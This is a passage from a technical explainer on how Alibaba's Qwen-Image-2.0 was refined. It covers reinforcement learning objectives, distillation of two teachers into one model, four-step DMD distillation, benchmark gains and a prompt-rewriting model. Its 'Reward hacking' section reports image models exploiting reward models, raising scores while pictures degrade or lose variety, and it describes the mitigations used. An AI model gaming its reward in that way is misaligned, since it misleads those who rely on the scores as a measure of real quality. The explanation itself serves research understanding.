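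With several rewards, the team computes the advantage for each one and then takes a weighted average:

| | Picture 1 | Picture 2 | Picture 3 | Picture 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment score | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Aesthetic score | 3.2 | 3.4 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Alignment advantage | −1.41 | 0 | 0 | 1.41 |
| Aesthetic advantage | 0 | 1.41 | −1.41 | 0 |
| Combined, with equal weights | −0.71 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0.71 |

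If the team averaged the raw scores, picture 4 would win easily with 3.6, and the aesthetic scores would hardly matter because they are so close together. Calculating a separate advantage for each reward gives both equal influence, but it also makes a difference of 0.2 in aesthetics count as much as 1 in following the prompt. This makes sense only if the aesthetic model can reliably detect differences that small.

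### Flow-GRPO's random sampler

The ratio r requires a probability, which an ordinary flow model doesn't provide. Once the starting noise is fixed, every denoising step follows from the one before, so there is only one possible next latent. Without randomness, the model also explores less. Liu and colleagues solved both problems by adding fresh noise at every step:

new x = x_t − Δ · [v + s² / (2t) · n] + s · √Δ · z

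Here n = x_t + (1 − t) · v is the network's estimate of the noise in the latent, z is a new random number from the standard bell curve, and s sets the strength of the randomness. With s = 0, this is the ordinary denoising step. The extra term inside the brackets removes more of the old noise to compensate for the new noise, so the latents at each noise level keep the same overall distribution.

In the earlier one-number example, the image value is 1 and the noise is 0.6. At t = 0.75 the latent is 0.7 and the velocity is −0.4, so n = 0.7 + 0.25 × (−0.4) = 0.6, which is correct. The ordinary step with Δ = 0.25 moves the latent to 0.8. With s = 0.5, the new latent instead comes from a bell curve centred on 0.775 with a standard deviation of 0.25. If the draw is 0.9, the picture turns out well, and an update to the network then moves the centre to 0.8, the ratio r for this step is about 1.05,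 meaning that 0.9 is now about 1.05 times as likely as before.

GRPO can now treat each denoising step as a decision and adjust its probability according to the finished picture's advantage. Liu and colleagues applied this to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and raised its score on GenEval, a test of object counts, colours and positions, from 63% to 95%. They also found that the pictures generated during training needn't be good. Making them in 10 steps instead of 40 sped up training more than fourfold without lowering the final reward. After training, the model still used 40 steps.

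### DiffusionNFT's forward-process objective

*DiffusionNFT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) doesn't use step probabilities. It takes a finished picture, mixes new noise into it (the "forward" process, the reverse of generation), and trains the network to predict the velocity, as in ordinary flow matching. The reward determines whether the network moves its prediction towards that picture's velocity or away from it.

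The method first converts the advantage into a number ρ between 0 and 1, with 0.5 for an average picture. (Both papers call this number r.) It then minimises

loss = ρ · (v⁺ − v)² + (1 − ρ) · (v⁻ − v)²

where v is the true velocity for that picture and noise. The two predictions combine the network in training with the older copy that made the picture:

v⁺ = β · v_new + (1 − β) · v_old

v⁻ = (1 + β) · v_old − β · v_new

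With β = 1, v⁺ is simply the new prediction, and v⁻ is its mirror image on the other side of the old one. For a single picture, the loss is then smallest at

v_new = v_old + (2ρ − 1) · (v − v_old)

A perfect picture (ρ = 1) pulls the prediction all the way to v, an average one leaves it alone, and the worst possible one (ρ = 0) pushes it equally far in the opposite direction. Suppose v_old is 0.2 and v is 0.6, and an advantage of 2 or more counts as perfect:

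| Score | Advantage | ρ | Best new prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1.41 | 0.15 | −0.08 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 1.41 | 0.85 | 0.48 |

The method needs only finished pictures, so they can come from any sampler, including the ordinary one without added randomness. In direct comparisons, Zheng and colleagues found the method 3 to 25 times as efficient as Flow-GRPO. On GenEval it reached 0.98 within about 1,000 training steps, while Flow-GRPO reached 0.95 after more than 5,000. The bad pictures were essential, because rewards collapsed almost at once without the second term.

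### Which objective the Qwen team used

The reports don't specify which of the two methods was used. Zhao and colleagues describe an "adapted GRPO framework" and cite both methods. Xu and colleagues explain both as background but don't name the loss they used in their own training.

One detail suggests that Xu and colleagues used DiffusionNFT or something close to it. They generate the training pictures with a "40-step ODE solver", the ordinary sampler, which solves an ordinary differential equation without added randomness. Flow-GRPO needs that randomness to compute its step probabilities. Another hint comes from Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), who use a very similar recipe for their 6-billion-parameter model Swift-Image and name DiffusionNFT as the objective in *Exploring the Performance Frontier of Compact Unified Image Generation Models*. But the Qwen team may have modified either method,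 and anyone trying to reproduce the training would have to guess.

### Guidance in sampling but not in training

Reinforcement learning runs the network twice over, first to make the pictures and then to learn from them. Classifier-free guidance, which exaggerates the prompt's effect, can be on or off in each phase. According to Zhao and colleagues, earlier methods disagree: Flow-GRPO uses guidance in both phases and DiffusionNFT in neither. Xu and colleagues tried three combinations:

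| Guidance when making pictures | Guidance when learning | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Training becomes unstable and the pictures end up incoherent |
| No | No | Rewards rise, but the model loses artistic styles and knowledge, such as what celebrities look like |
| Yes | No | Training is stable and the model keeps its styles and knowledge |

The team chose the third option. Guidance gives the reward models better pictures to score. Leaving it out of the learning phase saves computation and avoids training the predictions with and without the prompt together, which is hard to keep stable. Hu and colleagues chose the same combination and add that it also gives the network's unguided predictions some of the benefit of guidance. This makes sense because the network learns from better pictures than it could make without guidance.

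Without guidance, the rewards kept improving while the model got worse. None of the reward models specifically measures whether the model can still draw a particular celebrity or paint in a particular style, so nothing in training stopped it from losing those abilities.

This may also explain why Zheng and colleagues had good results without guidance. Training on several rewards raised their model's GenEval score without guidance from 0.24 to 0.94, compared with 0.63 for the untrained model with guidance. But they measured object counts, legible text and general preference scores, which could all rise even as a model lost the ability to reproduce styles and faces. Their model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, may also depend less on guidance than Qwen-Image-2.0 does to reproduce what it has learned. Xu and colleagues again show only example images, for four prompts, though a collapse into incoherent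 images is easy to recognize.

### Reward hacking

A reward model only approximates human judgement, so training can exploit its errors. In what researchers call reward hacking, the score rises but the pictures get worse or less varied. When Liu and colleagues trained a model to score well on GenEval without any safeguard, an automatic measure of image quality fell from 4.07 to 2.77 out of 5. When they trained for human preference instead, quality held up, but different starting noise gave nearly identical pictures. With a penalty for straying too far from the original model, the GenEval score was just as high and image quality was 4.01, though training took longer.

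The Qwen team encountered reward exploitation when it applied the objective at all 40 denoising steps, and the pictures deteriorated within a few training iterations. Training on only some of the steps, mostly the early, noisy ones, slowed the exploitation. Xu and colleagues consider structure and layout, which the early steps determine, to be more robust targets. A plausible reason is that late steps mainly change fine texture, where a model can raise its score by adding patterns that mean nothing to a person, and that this is easier than exploiting the reward by rearranging a whole scene.

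Xu and colleagues don't say which steps they selected or show results for other selections. They include the formula for a penalty like Liu and colleagues' in their background section, but don't say whether they used it.

### Choosing prompts and weights

If all the pictures generated for a prompt get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Before reinforcement learning, the team therefore had the base model generate a group of pictures for each candidate prompt, and kept the prompt only if the gap between the best and worst scores exceeded a threshold. A group with scores of 2, 3, 3 and 4 has a gap of 2, while a group with scores from 3.50 to 3.52 has a gap of only 0.02, so its prompt would almost certainly be dropped.

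The filter thus removes many of the groups that would produce an illusory advantage, though Xu and colleagues present it only as a way to save computation. This protection may weaken during training, because the filter uses the base model's pictures and the model may make more uniform ones as it trains. The filter also discards prompts on which every attempt fails, which are left to the data flywheel.

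The team sorted the remaining prompts into categories such as portraits, landscapes and typography, each with its own reward weights. The portrait reward counts for more on portrait prompts, and the alignment reward counts for more on typography prompts. A single set of weights could make the model drift towards one style. Xu and colleagues don't publish the weights.

### Merging two teachers into one model

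The team ran reinforcement learning separately for generation and editing, which produced two specialised models. Each may get worse at the other's task, and Alibaba wanted one model for both. The last stage, on-policy distillation, trains a third model, the student, to imitate the two specialists, its teachers. (The distillation that produces the four-step model is a separate procedure with a different aim.)

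The student starts as a copy of the base model and works like this:

1. The student generates a picture for a prompt, and the software saves the latent at every denoising step.
2. The generation teacher or the editing teacher, depending on the task, predicts a velocity for each of those latents.
3. Training reduces the squared difference between the student's velocities and the teacher's.

Over the N steps, the loss is

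L = Σ_n ‖v_student(x_n, t_n) − v_teacher(x_n, t_n)‖²

"On-policy" means that the student generates the latents x_n itself. If it were trained only on latents generated by the teacher, it wouldn't learn to correct its own errors. A small early error could lead it to a latent that the teacher never reaches, which its training wouldn't have covered.

Xu and colleagues support the loss with a theorem by Joe Benton and colleagues. It limits the Wasserstein-2 distance between the student's pictures and the teacher's, which measures how far one collection of pictures would have to move to turn into the other:

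distance ≤ √(average squared velocity difference) · exp(∫ L_t dt)

L_t measures how sharply the teacher's velocity can change when the latent changes slightly. If L_t averages 3, the second factor is about 20. The theorem guarantees that a student with zero loss makes the same range of pictures as its teacher. For a student with a small remaining loss, the guarantee may be too loose to be useful, because the factor grows exponentially with L_t and nobody has reported L_t for this model.

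This stage needs no reward models, so the student can't exploit them directly, though it can inherit flaws from its teachers. The stage also builds guidance into the student, as described earlier.

Xu and colleagues also tried an alternative they call Mix-RL, which trains one model on both tasks with all the rewards together. In their example pictures, Mix-RL improves on the base model, but the distilled student produces sharper detail and follows the prompt more closely than Mix-RL does. In edited portraits, Mix-RL still changes some faces or leaves complex edits unfinished. The team attributes this to conflicts between the two tasks' goals.

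The comparison includes no scores, and Xu and colleagues don't say whether both approaches used the same amount of computing. They also don't compare the student with its teachers, which would show how much quality is lost in the merger. Still, other developers have come to similar conclusions. *WeLM-Image* (2026) describes separate teachers for generation and editing, and warns that mixed training may not reach the best possible result in either. Hu and colleagues trained separate experts, including several for particular kinds of editing, and merged them by on-policy distillation. Their model's average score on five editing tests rose from 3.98 to 4.16 out of 5 after reinforcement learning.

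### How much the model improved

Xu and colleagues measured the gain on Qwen-Image-Bench, an Alibaba test in which an AI judge scores pictures out of 100:

| | Base | RL | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 52.29 | 54.39 | 2.10 |
| Aesthetics | 57.10 | 58.67 | 1.57 |
| Alignment | 57.64 | 59.28 | 1.64 |
| Real-world fidelity | 47.54 | 51.83 | 4.29 |
| Creative generation | 58.22 | 64.94 | 6.72 |
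| Overall | 55.23 | 57.84 | 2.61 |

Aesthetics and alignment improved least, although each had its own reward model. The gains in the other categories could mean that the training generalised well, but there are two reasons for caution.

The judge isn't fully independent. In *Qwen-Image-Bench*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) built the judge from a Qwen model, as the Qwen team did with its reward models, and several people worked on both projects. The judge and the reward models may therefore share some preferences, which would inflate the gain. However, the judge learned from the ratings of 80 professionally trained annotators, and its rankings of models agree closely with those of human experts.

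Prompt rewriting could also have affected the result. Xu and colleagues don't say whether they used the Prompt Enhancer with both the base and RL models, only one, or neither. On the same benchmark, Hu and colleagues' prompt rewriter raised Swift-Image's score from 51.10 to 56.33, twice the gain in the table, and creative generation again improved most. If only the RL model used the Prompt Enhancer, the table would provide little evidence about the effect of reinforcement learning.

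Human votes provide better evidence. In public "arenas", users see two pictures from unnamed models and choose the one they prefer. The votes determine each model's Elo rating, a system from chess. The model's rating for generation rose from 1115 to 1193, and its rating for editing from 1256 to 1349. In the standard Elo formula, a model with a lead of d points wins a share of votes equal to

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

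For generation, d is 78, so the power of ten is 0.64 and the share is 1/1.64, or 61%. For editing, a lead of 93 points gives 63%. In a direct contest, voters should prefer the RL model's picture to the base model's about three times in five. That is a clear improvement, though not every user would notice it in every picture. Generation improved in all eight arena sub-categories, with the largest gains in 3D modelling (93 points) and photorealism (91).

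### One name for two pipelines

The May and June reports both call their model Qwen-Image-2.0-RL, but they describe its training differently:

| | May report | June report |
|---|---|---|
| Second editing reward | Consistency of everything the edit should leave alone | Face identity |
| Reward weights | Adjusted during training | Set for each category of prompt |
| Generation and editing | One training process | Two teachers, merged by on-policy distillation |
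| Evidence of improvement | Example pictures | Example pictures, Qwen-Image-Bench, Elo ratings |

The June report seems more likely to describe a newer model than the same one in more detail, because the May report's single process resembles Mix-RL, which the June report treats as an inferior alternative. The June report also mentions a visual consistency reward in passing, so the two sets of rewards may differ less than the table suggests.

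Zhao and colleagues give Qwen-Image-2.0 a generation Elo rating of 1168 as of 22 April 2026, between the June report's 1115 for the base model and 1193 for the RL model. That would fit an earlier RL model, but ratings also shift as rivals and votes are added, so the comparison is inconclusive. The gains of 78 and 93 points therefore apply to the June model, and the May report has no comparable figures for its own model.

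## Cutting generation from 40 steps to 4

After reinforcement learning, the model still takes 40 steps to make a picture, and merging the two teachers by on-policy distillation doesn't change that. To cut the number of steps, Zhao and colleagues trained another student, Qwen-Image-2.0-Distillation, which needs only four passes through the image network. They describe the method but give no scores for the result. A month later, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Image-Flash*, described a four-step version of Qwen-Image-2.0 made with the same method, and measured it. (The lead author, Tianhe Wu, is not the Wu of the first Qwen-Image report.)

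### Why the ordinary model fails in four steps

At every step, the ordinary model estimates an average over all the pictures that still fit the noisy latent. In the earlier toy case, with pictures at +1 and −1, four steps were enough to settle on one of them. Suppose each picture now comes in two versions, with short-haired and long-haired cats at 0.9 and 1.1, and short-haired and long-haired dogs at −0.9 and −1.1. From the same starting noise of 0.6, the first three of four equal steps go as before and bring the latent to 0.49. In the last step, the model estimates an average of 0.97 instead of 1.00, and the latent ends there, on a cat whose coat is between short and long. At t = 0.25, the noise blurs the picture's value by about t / (1 − t) = 0.33, more than the 0.2 between short and long hair, so the best estimate is a blend. A 40-step run takes its last step from t = 0.025, where the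 blur is only 0.026, and nearly always ends on one coat or the other. A real model run in only four steps has the same problem, with far more details to blend.

*Decoupled DMD* (2025), a paper from another Alibaba lab and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, compares this with language models. The sentence "The richest person in the world is" could continue with "Elon Musk" or "Bill Gates". A model that chose both words at once might write "Elon Gates", because the right surname depends on the first name. Image models similarly form the composition before the detail, so they can't generate a cat's fur until the latent contains the cat's overall shape.

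### Copying the path or matching the results

One group of methods trains the student to follow the teacher's path in fewer steps. In progressive distillation, the student learns to cover two of the teacher's steps in one. It then becomes the teacher for the next round, so 40 steps become 20, then 10, then 5. Consistency models learn to jump from any point on a path to its end.

These methods give the student an exact target for each starting noise, which can be hard to learn. With very small steps, the toy teacher turns a noise of 0.6 into 0.9 and a noise of 0.7 into 1.1. Noise just above 0 becomes a cat, and noise just below 0 becomes a dog. A student with only a few passes tends to smooth over such jumps and produce blends near them. Wu and colleagues add that copying a path point by point can pass errors from the teacher's sampler on to the student.

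The other family of methods only requires the student's pictures, as a set, to resemble the teacher's. In the toy case, the student can match starting noises to animals in any way, as long as each of the four animals comes from a quarter of the noises. Some of these methods train a discriminator to tell the two sets of pictures apart. Distribution matching distillation (DMD), which Tianwei Yin and colleagues introduced in 2024, compares the sets using two diffusion models.

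*Decoupled DMD* compares several methods on SDXL, an older image model, with four steps each:

| Method | Approach | FID (lower is better) | ImageReward (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LCM | Consistency | 22.27 | 39.56 |
| Turbo | Discriminator | 27.27 | 46.09 |
| Lightning | Progressive, with discriminator | 24.49 | 57.48 |
| DMD2 | DMD, with discriminator | 18.95 | 71.01 |
| Decoupled DMD | DMD2 with different noise levels | 17.80 | 78.61 |

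FID is the same measure as gFID, and ImageReward is an automatic estimate of human preference. DMD2, the improved version of DMD by Yin's group, clearly outperforms the older methods, though its discriminator makes it a hybrid. Zhao and colleagues chose DMD because it had proved stable and worked on many kinds of image model.

### Distribution matching distillation, step by step

DMD relies on a quantity called the score, the direction in which a noisy latent would have to change to become more probable:

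s(x_t) = ∇ log p_t(x_t)

Here p_t is the probability distribution of the latents at noise level t, and ∇ gives the direction of steepest increase. For a bell curve with mean m and variance σ², the score at x is −(x − m) / σ², which points towards the mean and grows with distance from it.

Computing the score from a flow-matching network's output takes little extra computation. The network's velocity v gives the estimated noise n = x_t + (1 − t) · v, and the score is −n / t. DMD can therefore use the teacher without modification.

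Training involves three networks: the student, the frozen teacher and an auxiliary "fake" model, which learns what the student's pictures look like. Each round goes as follows:

1. The student makes a picture x_θ from a prompt and some starting noise, where θ stands for the student's parameters.
2. The software picks a noise level t and mixes in new noise ξ, which gives x_t = (1 − t) · x_θ + t · ξ.
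3. The teacher estimates s_real, the score of x_t among noisy versions of the teacher's pictures.
4. The fake model estimates s_fake, the score of x_t among noisy versions of the student's pictures.
5. The difference between the two scores updates the student.
6. The fake model trains on the student's new pictures by ordinary flow matching.

The gradient for step 5 is

∇_θ L = E[(s_fake − s_real) · ∇_θ x_θ]

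E is the average over prompts, noise and noise levels, and the last factor measures how the picture changes with the student's parameters. Training moves the parameters against this gradient, which makes the student's pictures more typical of the teacher's output and less typical of the student's current output.

For a one-number example, let the teacher's pictures follow a bell curve with mean 0 and the student's one with mean 2, both with variance 1. At t = 0.5, mixing in noise halves the means to 0 and 1. The variance becomes 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 in both cases. The scores are then

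s_real = −x_t / 0.5 = −2x_t

s_fake = −(x_t − 1) / 0.5 = −2x_t + 2

Their difference is 2 for every x_t. If the student can shift its mean directly, the gradient is also 2, so an update with a learning rate of 0.1 lowers the mean from 2 to 1.8. The fake model then retrains on the shifted pictures, the difference falls to 1.8, and the next update lowers the mean to 1.62. After ten rounds the mean is about 0.7, and it keeps approaching 0.

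Without that retraining, the difference would stay at 2. The mean would reach 0 after ten rounds and then keep falling, to −0.2, −0.4 and so on, because the fake model would still describe the student as it was before the updates.

The noise level determines what the comparison can detect. With a lot of noise, only composition and broad areas of colour survive, so the difference between the two scores reflects those. With little noise, it reflects edges and texture. Training needs a range of noise levels to correct all of these.

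A student model that generates images in four steps must also train on partly denoised latents. DMD2 takes these from the student's own earlier steps, so the student trains on the same kind of input it will receive during generation. The basic method needs prompts but no training images.

### The role of guidance

Classifier-free guidance complicates this account. In theory, s_real should be the teacher's ordinary score for the prompt. In practice, according to *Decoupled DMD*, that gives poor results on large text-to-image models, so developers use the guided score, while the fake model runs without guidance. The push on the student then has two parts:

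(s_prompt − s_fake) + (w − 1) · (s_prompt − s_without)

Here s_prompt and s_without are the teacher's scores with and without the prompt, and w is the guidance strength. The first part is distribution matching as the theory describes it. The second part comes from guidance alone and doesn't involve the fake model.

In the one-number example, suppose the teacher's pictures have a mean of 0 with the prompt and 1 without it, and w is 4. At t = 0.5, the first part is −m for a student with mean m, and the second part is 3 × (−1) = −3. They cancel only at m = −3, so the student's mean settles there instead of at the teacher's 0. With the second part alone, the student's mean would keep falling.

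Experiments on real models showed a similar split between the two parts. A student trained with the guidance part alone quickly learned to make good pictures in a few steps, but its pictures then became oversaturated and noisy until training collapsed. With the matching part alone, four-step pictures were reasonable but much worse. The paper concludes that guidance teaches the student to work in few steps, while distribution matching keeps the training stable.

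Another experiment shows how the matching part does this. The researchers trained a student with guidance alone, and trained a fake model on the student's pictures without letting it influence the student. The student's pictures developed a checkerboard pattern. When the researchers added noise to one of these pictures, the fake model's prediction of the clean picture still contained the pattern, but the teacher's did not. Subtracting one score from the other would therefore have pushed the student to remove the pattern.

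In an improved version, the four-step student applies guidance only at noise levels it still has to resolve, since guidance at noisier levels would exaggerate a composition already in place. Matching continues at all levels, because colours can still go wrong late. On Lumina-Image-2.0, an open image model, limiting guidance this way raised the human preference score from 10.34 to 11.59 and the prompt-following score from 83.90 to 85.85. The original 50-step model scored 9.62 on preference and 87.20 on prompt following. Both distilled models therefore beat the original on preference but followed prompts less well, so a preference score alone can make distillation look better than it is.

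Zhao and colleagues cite this work but define s_real as the teacher's score for the prompt, without mentioning guidance. Wu and colleagues do the same. If the findings on guidance apply to Qwen-Image-2.0, the team probably used the guided score and trained the student to produce exaggerated versions of the teacher's pictures.

### How much faster four steps are

The number of steps falls tenfold, but the reduction in network passes depends on whether the 40-step model uses guidance. Wu and colleagues list both Base and RL at 80 passes, which fits 40 steps with guidance, so the reduction from those models is twentyfold. It is only tenfold from the merged student in the June reinforcement learning report, which has guidance built in. Building guidance into a few-step student by distillation goes back at least to *Imagine Flash* (2024).

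wuli.art advertises a speed-up of more than 20 times for its *Qwen Image 2512 Turbo LoRA* (2025), an add-on for an updated version of the first Qwen-Image. It breaks the figure down similarly, attributing a factor of 2 to removing guidance and the rest to using fewer steps.

Users will notice a speed-up smaller than the 20-fold cut in network passes, because rewriting the prompt, encoding it and decoding the finished latent take as long as before. Neither Alibaba paper gives the timings needed to calculate the overall gain, but suppose one pass takes 0.2 seconds and everything else takes 3 seconds. The 80-pass model then needs 19 seconds and the four-pass model 3.8, so the picture arrives five times as fast. Any further speed-up would have to come mainly from the other 3 seconds.

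### The pictures in the May report

Zhao and colleagues support their claims with side-by-side portraits, landscapes and natural scenes from the 40-step and four-step models. They call the results visually comparable. The comparison includes no dense text, although the team lists text rendering among the abilities it wanted to preserve and promotes the model for slides and posters. Blending several possible images also does the most damage to thin strokes, such as those in small text.

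The teacher's identity is also unclear. The text names Base as both the starting point and the multi-step teacher, but the pictures compare the student with RL. If the student learned only from Base, matching RL would mean surpassing its teacher. That is possible, since DMD with guidance can produce pictures that people prefer to the teacher's, but a few examples can't show that it happened here. The team may also have used RL somewhere in the distillation without saying so.

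### Scores for the four-step model

Wu and colleagues fill many of these gaps. They don't say whether their model, Qwen-Image-Flash, is the May report's Qwen-Image-2.0-Distillation, so their scores are better evidence about the method than about the model in the May report.

Their generation test has 600 prompts each for landscapes, portraits and text-heavy pictures. Two AI models from other companies, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT 5.5, score each picture from 1 to 5. Each cell below gives Gemini's score first:

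| | Passes | Landscapes | Portraits | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 80 | 3.52 / 4.24 | 3.64 / 4.30 | 3.08 / 3.73 |
| RL | 80 | 3.98 / 4.34 | 3.82 / 4.47 | 3.41 / 3.88 |
| Qwen-Image-Flash | 4 | 3.95 / 4.34 | 3.85 / 4.37 | 3.14 / 3.76 |

The four-step model is practically level with RL on landscapes and close to it on portraits, but only slightly better than Base on text. The pictures in the May report therefore cover the subjects on which distillation seems to reduce quality least. Wu and colleagues acknowledge small flaws in lettering and some leftover noise.

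On Qwen-Image-Bench, the four-step model again lands between the other two. The last column gives the share of RL's gain over Base that it keeps:

| | Base | Qwen-Image-Flash | RL | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 52.29 | 53.46 | 54.39 | 56% |
| Aesthetics | 57.10 | 57.49 | 58.67 | 25% |
| Alignment | 57.64 | 58.84 | 59.28 | 73% |
| Real-world fidelity | 47.54 | 49.63 | 51.83 | 49% |
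| Creative generation | 58.22 | 59.23 | 64.94 | 15% |
| Overall | 55.23 | 56.18 | 57.84 | 36% |

The 4-step model beats Base with a twentieth of the passes, which is impressive, but it loses about two thirds of the overall gain from reinforcement learning and nearly all of the gain in creative generation. The Base and RL scores are the same as in the June reinforcement learning report, so it is also unclear here which models used the Prompt Enhancer.

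For editing, GPT 5.5 compared pairs of results on GEditBench v2, a public test with 1,200 requests. The Elo ratings were 1081 for Base, 1087 for the four-step model and 1112 for RL. Base and the four-step model are too close to rank, but RL's lead over the four-step model is larger than the margins of error and corresponds to winning about 54% of comparisons.

Results on the team's own editing test are more mixed. The four-step model's average score from Gemini is higher than its editing teacher's (2.97 to 2.77), but its average from GPT is slightly lower (3.41 to 3.44). Its scores from both are higher for style transfer and lower for text editing. GPT's text editing score fell from 3.69 to 3.13, which is a good reason to use the slower model for tasks like correcting a word on a poster.

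### Which prompts and which teacher

Wu and colleagues also found that applying DMD in the obvious way can ruin the model. They trained students on five sets of prompts, with 2,000 updates of 64 examples each. That is only 128,000 examples, compared with at least 40 million samples in supervised fine-tuning. The scores below again give Gemini's first:

| Training prompts | Score on text | Average score |
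|---|---|---|
| Landscapes | 3.01 / 3.77 | 3.30 / 4.13 |
| Portraits | 3.12 / 3.76 | 3.42 / 4.15 |
| Text-heavy pictures | 1.97 / 2.64 | 2.63 / 3.29 |
| Landscapes and portraits | 3.04 / 3.62 | 3.40 / 4.06 |
| All three | 2.05 / 2.54 | 3.02 / 3.62 |

Training on text-heavy prompts made the student much worse at rendering text, while training on portraits alone gave the best average score. Wu and colleagues conclude that broad or well-targeted data doesn't necessarily help distillation, but they don't identify the cause.

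A possible explanation is that a DMD student usually starts as a copy of its teacher, so it can already draw letters and only needs to learn to take larger steps. It may be able to learn that from portraits without its lettering getting worse. With text-heavy prompts, its training signal is the difference between two networks' estimates rather than a correct page, and errors in that difference could damage the lettering it is meant to preserve. The small gaps in the table, such as 3.42 against 3.40, probably mean nothing, but the drop on text is too large to dismiss.

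When Wu and colleagues used the model trained with reinforcement learning as the only teacher, the student improved at first, then began to produce distorted shapes and follow prompts less well. They suspect that reinforcement learning makes the teacher's range of images harder for a four-step student to match.

The team solved this by choosing the teacher for each step. Base alone guides the first three steps, which fix the structure, and the target score for the fourth is an equal mix of Base and RL. This averaged 3.56 from Gemini and 4.15 from GPT, against 3.41 and 4.09 for Base. For the final model, the team trained on generation and editing in equal parts, which raised the averages slightly, to 3.65 and 4.16. If the team was already using this recipe in May, it would explain how a student of Base could come close to RL in the May pictures.

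### Loss of variety

A few-step student can make excellent pictures that all look alike. The risk follows from what DMD minimises, the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL = Σ p_student · log(p_student / p_teacher)

The sum runs over all possible pictures. In the toy case, the teacher makes each of the four animals 25% of the time. A student that makes only the two cats, 50% each, gets a penalty of log(0.5 / 0.25) = 0.69. A student that makes even a few blends the teacher never makes gets an infinite penalty, or a very large one once noise blurs the distributions. The objective therefore penalizes making bad pictures much more than leaving out good ones.

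At low noise levels, the scores also fail to show that dogs are missing. Near a cat, the teacher's score is the same as that of a fake model trained without images of dogs, because both point to the nearest cat. The scores differ only at high noise levels, where cats and dogs blur together.

*Flash-DMD* (2025) adds reinforcement learning in a later phase of distillation and reports that its method prevents this kind of collapse. Before the Qwen-Image-Flash paper, Tianhe Wu had also worked on a version of DMD that preserves diversity.

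Unfortunately, Wu and colleagues don't measure variety in Qwen-Image-Flash. They list diversity among the qualities that existing tests don't fully capture, but their judges look at one picture at a time and score only prompt-following and technical quality. A student model that drew the same face for every portrait could still score well. An easy test would be to generate twenty pictures from one prompt with each model and measure how much each model's pictures differ.

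### Qwen-Image-2.1-Turbo and other fast models

Distilled versions are now common, but many use more than four steps. Baidu's *ERNIE-Image-Turbo* and Z-Image both take eight. Alibaba's other lab adopted Decoupled DMD for Z-Image. Hu and colleagues report that distribution matching even improved Swift-Image's overall editing score.

Nvidia has released a four-step version of the first Qwen-Image, also under the name Qwen-Image-Flash. According to ComfyUI Wiki's *Nvidia Qwen-Image-Flash* (2026), the model uses DMD2 and keeps the original's 20 billion parameters. Its noise levels are 1, 0.9, 0.75, 0.5 and 0, so the first step covers a tenth of the range and the last covers half. Most of the steps therefore go to composition, and the detail is left to a single large step, in which an ordinary model would produce a blend.

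Alibaba's public release, Qwen-Image-2.1-Turbo, uses 8 steps rather than the 4 in its research. It came out in October 2026 and has the same 7 billion parameters as the ordinary Qwen-Image-2.1, which uses 40 steps, according to gen-ai.news' *Alibaba Qwen Releases Qwen-Image-2.1-Turbo, an 8-Step 7B Image Model* (2026). The extra steps may be meant to preserve the quality of lettering, the four-step model's main weakness, but Alibaba hasn't given a reason.

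It is still unclear how much quality Turbo loses. Qwen presents it with showcases of portraits, poses, transparent images and posters, which can't show how often it fails. gen-ai.news gives no scores either, and leaves teams that adopt Turbo to compare it with the 40-step model themselves.

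## The module that rewrites the user's prompt

A separate language model, the Prompt Enhancer, usually expands the user's prompt before it reaches the image network. The Qwen team trained the enhancer from Qwen3.5-9B, a general language model with 9 billion parameters, so it is larger than the 7-billion-parameter network that draws the picture.

### Short requests and long captions

The image network learned largely from detailed captions, some of which transcribe every label on a slide, but people tend to type short requests like "poster for my café". Zhao and colleagues see this mismatch as a bottleneck for posters, infographics, storyboards and charts, which depend on a layout the request doesn't specify.

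Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen-Text-to-Image API Reference*, the manual for developers who use the model over the internet, gives an example of a rewrite. The request, 15 words long in English, asks for a cheerful, seated orange tabby cat in a realistic style. The rewritten prompt has about 170 words and adds a wooden floor, a half-open window, a courtyard outside, potted plants on the windowsill and slightly contracted pupils.

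A capable language model could write such descriptions without special training, but they may not resemble the captions used to train the image network. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this for Qwen-Image-2.1 in *Qwen-Image-PE*, the Qwen team's later paper on prompt rewriting. They took 1,000 training captions, 1,000 prompts from a rewriter trained on captions, and 1,000 prompts from Qwen-3.8-Max, a general model. They ran all of these through the image model's text encoder and plotted the results as points. The trained rewriter's prompts overlapped more with the training captions than Qwen-3.8-Max's did. Plots of this kind distort distances, so the overlap is only suggestive.

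### Building the training data backwards

To train the Prompt Enhancer, the team needed short requests paired with good long versions. One way to get them is to have a strong language model expand short requests, as Tencent's researchers did with Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2025, *PromptEnhancer*). The Qwen team instead started with detailed image annotations and degraded them into short requests.

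A language model first sorts each annotation into one of four categories: general, portrait, text or complex text. The category determines which operations may apply, and the software picks some of these at random, with preset probabilities. The operations include simplifying the style, making the wording colloquial, and removing or blurring details of lighting, texture, layout or background. Changing the probabilities makes the requests vaguer or more precise.

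Here is an invented example in the text category. The annotation reads:

"A photograph shows a bakery window at dawn. Three round loaves with cracked, floury crusts stand in a row on a slate shelf. A brass lamp on the left casts warm light over them. A painted sign at top centre reads 'FRESH AT SIX' in cream serif letters."

| Operation | What changes | Reverse step |
|---|---|---|
| Remove lighting | The dawn and the lamp disappear | Bread looks inviting in warm light, so add a lamp and an early hour |
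| Remove texture | The crusts lose their cracks and flour | Describe the surface of the loaves |
| Blur the layout | The shelf, the row and the sign's position disappear | Put the loaves in a row and the sign above them |
| Make colloquial | The rest becomes "pic of a bakery window w/ 3 loaves, sign says FRESH AT SIX" | Choose a photograph and quote the sign exactly |

The last column, read from the bottom up, is a reasoning trace that leads from the short request to the full description. Each training example consists of the short request, the trace and the original annotation. The Prompt Enhancer learns to produce the trace and the annotation from the request.

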